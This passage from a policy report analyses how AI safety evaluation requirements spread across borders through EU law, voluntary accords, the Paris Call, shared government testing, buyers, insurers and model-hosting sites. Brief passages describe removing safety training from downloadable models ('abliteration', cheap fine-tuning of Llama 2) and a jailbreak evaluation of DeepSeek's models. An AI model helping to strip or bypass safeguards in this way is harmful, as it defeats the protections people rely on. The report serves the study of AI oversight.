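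The foundation's report names Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI as companies that voluntarily aligned with parts of the Code of Practice, and attributes this to their wish to keep access to the European market. All four develop models and sell in Europe, so this is better evidence about market access. But at least some large developers evaluated their models before EU law required it. Anthropic published its first policy on testing for catastrophic risks in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, almost two years before Article 55 applied. The Act can't have caused those policies. It may now make them harder to abandon, but that effect would be difficult to observe until a company tries.

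### Can a developer comply only in Europe?

Researchers disagree about whether developers will limit their compliance with European rules to Europe. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems, after which running a weaker parallel system made no economic sense. With AI, a developer can offer the same model in every market and change only the paperwork, giving European customers the full documentation and others the minimum. This is cheap because the developer has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

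Iradukunda (2025) replies in effect that this describes the wrong part of the law. The safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the developers that sign it.

The GDPR and the EU's AI rules differ less than Christoph's argument needs. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models, where rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself, provided the EU specifies them early enough. Christoph's account of the GDPR is also too simple, since many websites kept two standards and tracked Americans more than Europeans.

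Much of the disagreement goes away once the duties are taken separately.

| Part of compliance | Can it differ by market? |
|---|---|
| Testing the model's abilities | Hardly; one set of results describes the same model everywhere |
| Safeguards from training, such as refusing dangerous requests | Only if the developer makes a second version of the model |
| Filters and account checks around the model | Yes, according to the customer's location |
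| Protecting the model against theft | Hardly; a stolen copy is dangerous everywhere |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes |
| Release date | Yes |

Customers in Texas therefore use a model tested to European requirements if the developer sells the same model in both places. They benefit less if the developer responds to a bad test result by turning on a filter only in Europe.

Much depends on the kind of safeguard, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer earns €2.4 billion a year from a model, including €480 million from the EU. European testing and paperwork cost it €15 million whether it keeps one version or two.

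Outside the EU, the safeguards would cost €50 million a year, including sales lost when the model refuses harmless requests, and bring in €15 million from customers who prefer a safer product. As in the earlier software example, the company could instead offer a laxer version outside the EU. That is simple if the safeguard is an extra filter that can be switched off, but a second version of the model needs its own training and tests.

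| Yearly amount outside the EU | Filter around the model | Safeguard from training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | €50m | €50m |
| Gain from customers' trust | −€15m | −€15m |
| **Same safeguards everywhere** | **€35m** | **€35m** |
| Building and testing a second version | €8m | €90m |
| Identifying European customers | €4m | €4m |
| Separate records | €8m | €8m |
| **Two versions** | **€20m** | **€102m** |

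With a filter, the developer saves €15 million by protecting only Europeans, as Christoph would expect. With a safeguard built in through training, it saves €67 million by protecting everyone, as Iradukunda would expect. The cheaper choice changes when the cost of building and testing a second version reaches €23 million. Regulators influence which type of safeguard applies, because the more freedom the Code gives developers to choose, the more reason they have to choose safeguards they can switch off elsewhere.

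### Late and withheld releases

A developer can also release the model at different times in different markets. In the example, the model earns €200 million a month, €40 million of it in the EU. Suppose the European requirements take a month longer than the developer's own tests. The developer loses €200 million if it delays the release everywhere, but only €40 million if it delays just the EU release. In the second case, the evaluation protects nobody outside Europe during that month, and if it uncovers a serious problem, the model is already in use elsewhere. The incentive to stagger releases disappears if the developer's own tests are as thorough as the European ones, because the European requirements then add no delay.

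Leaving Europe altogether would cost this developer €480 million a year and save it €15 million plus the cost of safeguards there, so it stays. The maximum fine on a worldwide turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, so a one-in-ten chance of paying it adds €30 million to the expected cost of staying. A small developer that earned €10 million a year in the EU would not spend €15 million to remain, and its model would be missing from Europe without any dispute or announcement.

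Companies held AI products back from Europe for other reasons before Article 55 applied. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months after its wide release elsewhere, once it had answered questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, chiefly over the use of Europeans' data. Both companies evidently found it feasible to serve Europe late or not at all.

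European authorities also want access to the models. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* states that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and accessible to Europeans. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the EU plans to have its own wider testing capacity running by 2027. A recall would take a model away from the European companies that had built products on it, so developers may doubt that the Commission would order one except after a disaster.

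The United States can also block these models, as it did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cornelißen cites this as a warning to European businesses of how quickly a model can become unavailable, and advises them to design their software so that they can switch to another.

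## Other channels for AI evaluation requirements: publication, funding, developers and buyers

A developer that never sells in Europe does not have to evaluate its models for the European Commission, but it may still want to publish research, win a grant, rent computers, buy insurance or sell to a government elsewhere. The organizations that control these things could ask for test results before agreeing, as medical journals asked for a registration number before publishing clinical trials.

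### Conference rules on AI research

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, whose organisers decide which papers to accept. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering ethical questions and consequences for society. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to their work. The organisers sent some papers to ethics reviewers and rejected only a few on ethical grounds.

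Carolyn Ashurst and her colleagues later collected the statements from all of that year's papers. They concluded that such a rule needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. By then NeurIPS had replaced the rule with a checklist, introduced in 2021, which asks, for example, whether an ethics committee approved any research on people. A later version also asks about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. By 2025 NeurIPS rejected papers without review if they lacked the checklist, but authors could answer "no" to a question and explain why. ICML, another large conference, required an impact statement in 2025, and ICLR encouraged an ethics statement. None of the three conferences asked for results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

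Journals and conferences could easily ask authors to register their planned tests before training a model, along with the result they would consider dangerous. Reviewers could look up the dated entry in seconds. This would probably work for university researchers, whose careers depend on publication.

The leading developers can release models without publishing at a conference. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its own technical report left out the model's size and training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to peer review, and reviewers prompted the team to add details about the training data and the model's safety. But when *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, people had already been downloading R1 for eight months. Clinical trial investigators register their trials early because they will want to publish in a journal later, but a company that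 can sell a model without publishing a paper doesn't have that incentive.

### Grants and computing time

Stanford University has tried attaching a condition to grants from a large AI programme. Before receiving the money, researchers had to describe their project's risks to society and discuss with a faculty panel how to reduce them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, surveyed participants after a year. All were willing to go through it again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and researchers may have been polite about a process run by colleagues. Still, the panel saw each project before the work began, which a journal editor cannot do.

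A public funder could also require safety tests of any model trained with its money or on its computers, and check the results against the project's own records. But the requirement would cover only the projects it supports, as with the American rules on pathogen research. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national pool of computing power and data for American AI researchers. By comparison, technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

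Companies that rent out computing power are harder to avoid than public funders. Few suppliers can provide the tens of thousands of chips that a large training run needs, and a supplier can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. A supplier could go further and make safety tests a condition of the contract.

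Cloud companies have limited power to enforce evaluation requirements. Google, Meta and xAI own large data centres, so they would not need anyone's permission. The main cloud companies have also invested in some of their customers, Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. If they refused to serve those developers because of a test result, they would lose revenue and reduce the value of their investments.

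### Developers in the role of trial sponsors

A leading AI developer can use one set of tests for a model that people use almost everywhere, much as a drug company uses one trial protocol in hospitals in twelve countries. Developers' terms of use can also bind the businesses that build products on their models.

Many developers have written the equivalent of a protocol, usually called a safety framework. It lists the dangers the company will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model reaches a given level of ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits in their framework.

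This is a duty to pass the test, but each company sets its own limit, grades its own results and can change the limit. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The FDA, by contrast, will not accept worse records from a drug sponsor just because a competitor's were bad.

### The White House accord

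On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and includes a request that companies ensure their models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026).

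The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now promised.

| Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A staff team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
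| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The companies' promises remain voluntary, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

The White House could easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but that would show little about the quality of the audit, just as a Federalwide Assurance shows little about the quality of a foreign hospital's ethics committee. The planned controls are meant to monitor models in critical areas and keep them out of systems they should not enter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the companies will write the minimum standards themselves and, as far as the published terms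 show, choose their own auditors. The accord does not penalize a developer whose auditor is careless, whereas the FDA may reject a drug sponsor's data if an inspection finds careless monitoring.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access without any assurance that the results will be useful. Even with full access, an auditor needs a test that would show if something were wrong.

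The accord could nevertheless affect people abroad more than many laws do, because a control built into a model protects a user in Nairobi as much as one in Ohio, even if Kenya passes no law. It is harder to tell how much the accord has added, because the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

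According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Few companies have joined both the accord and the Call.

| Company | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | Signed | Did not sign |
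| Microsoft, Mistral | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Did not sign |

No Chinese company signed either document.

The Call is more specific about evaluation than the accord. Its signers commit to a common framework and shared technical standards for evaluating the most advanced models. They agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to build a public collection of testing methods. Developers also promise to be able to shut a model down during training and internal use as well as after release. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which on its clearest reading exempts work done before a model reaches the market.

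The promise of outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that does not let outsiders test its models today could keep that promise without changing anything. The signers also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires little of them where no authority has set any. Stanciuc notes that the Call contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth.

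The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy both include verification among the areas that need immediate results. The Canadian copy lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Governments seem to have found even the word "verification" sensitive, though nobody has explained the difference and it may be a drafting slip.

### The antitrust suit

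Medical journals enforced trial registration by acting together. AI developers that tried the same might break competition law.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development in favor of safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the rivals had agreed to progress more slowly than competition would require, so customers got less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules.

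Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

The suit is a greater threat to an agreement not to release models that fail a test than to an agreement on how to run the test, because only the first restricts what customers can buy, like the conduct alleged in the complaint. American law also treats technical standards fairly leniently. Since 2004, courts have had to weigh a standards body's benefits against any harm to competition, and if the body has registered its work with the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Developers could therefore write a common test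 with modest legal risk, but would need the government's help to agree on a common pass mark.

Drug companies had that help when they negotiated good clinical practice. The White House accord brought rivals and officials together eleven days after the suit, but it does not set a pace of development or a common limit.

### One test for several regulators

A sponsor can run one heart trial and submit the results to regulators in the United States, the EU and Japan. The nearest equivalent for AI is the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members finished their first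 joint guidance on good testing practice in July 2026.

Members had already tested models together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, covering academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Small differences in method, or in which company hosted the model, could change the results. In 2025 the network ran a second exercise, on safeguards in ten languages, and a third, on AI agents. The American and British institutes also tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. No regulator had to accept another's findings in any of these cases.

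Some disagreement comes from chance. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 20% of attempts and the rule is that it may not exceed 25%. If an institute makes $n$ attempts at a true success rate $p$, the typical error in its estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 attempts the error is 5.7 percentage points, and the model would fail through bad luck about 19 times in 100. With 500 attempts the error falls to 1.8 points, and the model would fail less than once in 100.

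Running more attempts does not resolve disagreements about method. One institute might give the model a single try at each task, while another counts a task as solved if any of ten tries works. If tries are independent, a model with a 5% chance of success on each one scores 5% under the first method and $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, under the second. Both figures are correct, but the 40% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 5% figure to a user who asks once. Testers may also give the model different software tools, use different people or models to grade the answers, or receive slightly different versions of the model.

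A protocol could fix each of these choices, as a trial protocol fixes the dose and the date of measurement, but it would be harder to keep up to date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, which engineers build to a specification. People discover what an AI model can do after training it, and sometimes only after release. Testers often have no settled right answer to compare a model with, so they show instead that it is no worse than an existing system. The owner of a product may not control when the model inside it changes.

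A careless test also tends to make a model look safe, because a model given poor instructions or bad tools fails at the dangerous task. Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial finds no difference between two drugs, so they want to see how the sponsor ran the trial. A regulator accepting foreign AI tests would need the same detail.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers who could write international AI safety standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have broad membership, including countries such as Egypt, Brazil and India, which gives their standards legitimacy. But they usually revise a standard only every five years, and most of the texts cost money to read. A small group of like-minded governments would be quicker and more expert, and could agree on safety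 limits, but would leave out China. The paper suggests a separate track with China for less contentious matters, such as incident response.

Secrecy is another obstacle. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about it to a campaign group that had sued for them. Foreign regulators cannot adopt a protocol they have not seen. But there are good reasons to keep some of it private, since a developer that has the questions can train its model on the answers. The US standards agency NIST is building a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI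 evaluation platform*). A workable arrangement would probably be to publish the method and share the questions only among the institutes.

The drug regulators also had a motive for their agreement that governments lack for AI evaluation. Each regulator already refused to approve a drug without trial data, so a common standard saved companies from repeating expensive work. Outside the EU, hardly any government requires developers to test models for catastrophic risks. A shared protocol would therefore save developers little work today, but it would make a requirement much easier for the next government to write.

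### What buyers ask for

A government or large company that buys AI can refuse products that have not passed its tests, and suppliers don't want to lose the sale. Some governments already put conditions on how a model behaves. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and politically neutral. Contracts had to include these terms, and a supplier that broke them would have to pay to remove its model. Under guidance issued that December, agencies were to ask suppliers for documents such as model cards, in which developers describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests.

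These terms concern political slant, but an agency could use the same contract to require a test for dangerous capabilities. In Europe, a group of public buyers has published model contract clauses for AI. The clauses are voluntary and cover particular uses, such as high-risk systems.

Buyers also ask for evidence of good management. Dhiman (2026) reports in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that American agencies and procurement processes increasingly expect suppliers to follow NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The main certificate a supplier can obtain is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard with 38 controls. Accredited bodies typically award it for three years, with a check every year. A buyer can easily verify the certificate, but it covers the company's procedures, not any particular model. A developer whose procedures set a lenient limit could hold the certificate, follow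 every procedure and still sell a model that helps people make weapons.

Colorado's 2024 AI law gave companies an incentive to follow voluntary standards by letting them cite the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so the incentive may not have lasted.

A supplier can satisfy a demanding customer by making a separate version of its product. In June 2025 Anthropic released Claude Gov for American national security agencies and said the model refused less often when working with classified material. Some buyers, then, want a less cautious product and have the power to ask for one.

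### What insurers and investors ask for

Fire insurers made many factory owners install sprinklers, and insurers could similarly require tests before covering an AI product. Some have begun to do this for ordinary mistakes. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offered cover for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model first, and the policy can pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Other insurers prefer to avoid the risk, and from January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, offered clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

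*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains that insurance for chatbot errors comes first because the victims are easy to identify and the losses are easy to add up. A catastrophe that crosses borders could cost more than any insurer could pay, and insurers lack the past cases needed to price it. In nuclear power, the state often covers losses above a ceiling. Without a similar scheme for AI, insurers will probably test for the errors that generate claims and exclude the disasters that evaluation requirements mainly address. Developers can also go without insurance unless a law requires it.

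Companies listed in the United States must already disclose their material risks to investors, and Microsoft warned in its 2018 annual report that AI algorithms may be flawed and data sets biased. Such warnings protect the company from later lawsuits but contain little information about how a particular model performed in a particular test. In February 2024, a shareholder proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, which is high for such a proposal but not enough to pass.

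The law on false statements to investors is more promising. If a developer put its test results in a listing document, a false figure could lead to a shareholder lawsuit and a regulatory penalty, much as a broken privacy policy can. Stock exchanges or securities regulators would first have to ask for the results. Private developers could avoid the demand by not listing, and an investor who insisted on tests could lose the deal to one who did not.

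### Models that anyone can download

Every channel so far depends on the developer keeping control of its model. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can copy and run the models. The strongest models of this kind come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. No conference, grant or American accord binds these companies, and many of the people who use their models never sign a contract with them.

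Downloadable models are the easiest to test because governments don't need the developer's permission. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The US competes with China in AI, so readers may want independent confirmation, and any institute can download the model and repeat the test.

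Neither a developer nor a regulator can recall copies of a downloadable model that people already have, so test results have to come before release to make a difference. Users can also remove the safeguards. The Paris Call mentions "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. A test of a downloadable model should therefore measure the version an attacker would make. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that even this copy stayed below the company's own threshold.

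China itself requires some models to pass a test, mainly concerning content that breaks Chinese rules, including political content. Under a 2024 technical standard for public AI services, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. A government can therefore set a numerical pass mark when it wants one, although a pass mark for refusals is simpler than one for biological weapons. The rule covers services offered to the public in China. Someone abroad who downloads the weights gets whatever refusals the developer trained into the model, but not the Chinese service's filters.

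The websites that distribute these models are the most likely gatekeepers. Most people download the models from a few sites, above all Hugging Face, which signed the Paris Call, and a site could refuse to host a large model that came without test results. But users could go to another site. In March 2023, copies of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had given only to approved researchers, spread through file-sharing networks within days.

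Cloud companies have more influence over businesses, which usually prefer renting a model to running one themselves. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, it said it had first put the model through red-teaming and safety evaluations. No law required Microsoft to test the foreign developer's model, and it did not need DeepSeek's consent. Unlike criminals, businesses that only need a working model would have little reason to look for an untested copy.

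The Paris Call asks for less than this. In it, developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards and the importance of addressing that risk while keeping the benefits of open models for research. It does not ask anyone to test a copy of a model with its safeguards removed before release.

### Ranking the channels

The table rates how well each channel could impose a duty to run an evaluation, report its results or pass it. The ratings are rough and assume that gatekeepers want to use their power, which few do at present.

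| Channel | Testing | Reporting | Passing | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' joint commitments, with auditors | Strong | Partial | Weak | Do not sign, or rewrite the framework |
| Shared government tests | Strong | Strong | Weak without a regulator | Withhold the model, unless its weights are public |
| Large buyers and cloud companies | Partial | Strong | Partial | Sell to other customers |
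| Insurers | Partial | Partial | Partial, for ordinary losses | Go uninsured |
| Public grants and computers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Use private money |
| Investors and listing rules | Weak | Partial | Weak | Stay private |
| Conferences | Weak | Partial | Weak | Publish the report oneself |

Developers are the first channel to use for testing requirements because they have the model before anyone else, and a handful of companies build most of the leading models. Their tests also apply wherever people use the model. However, the companies that sign testing commitments are the ones already testing. Shared government tests can partly correct for this because they also cover downloadable models whose developers signed no commitment.

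The best prospect for reporting is a common format that a customer insists on. The Paris Call promises such a format. A government that buys AI could require every supplier to use it, including suppliers whose home country did not sign the Call, and the cost would be small for a company that had already run the tests. Buyers have asked for model cards without requiring any particular test, so developers still choose what to show.

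These channels can do little to require that models pass an evaluation. A buyer or cloud company can turn down a model that fails, but the developer can still release it to everyone else. Companies that agreed on a common limit would have more effect, but would also risk the kind of lawsuit that the subscribers have already brought. A limit on every release therefore needs government backing. For a downloadable model, that would have to come from the developer's own government, before the weights are published.
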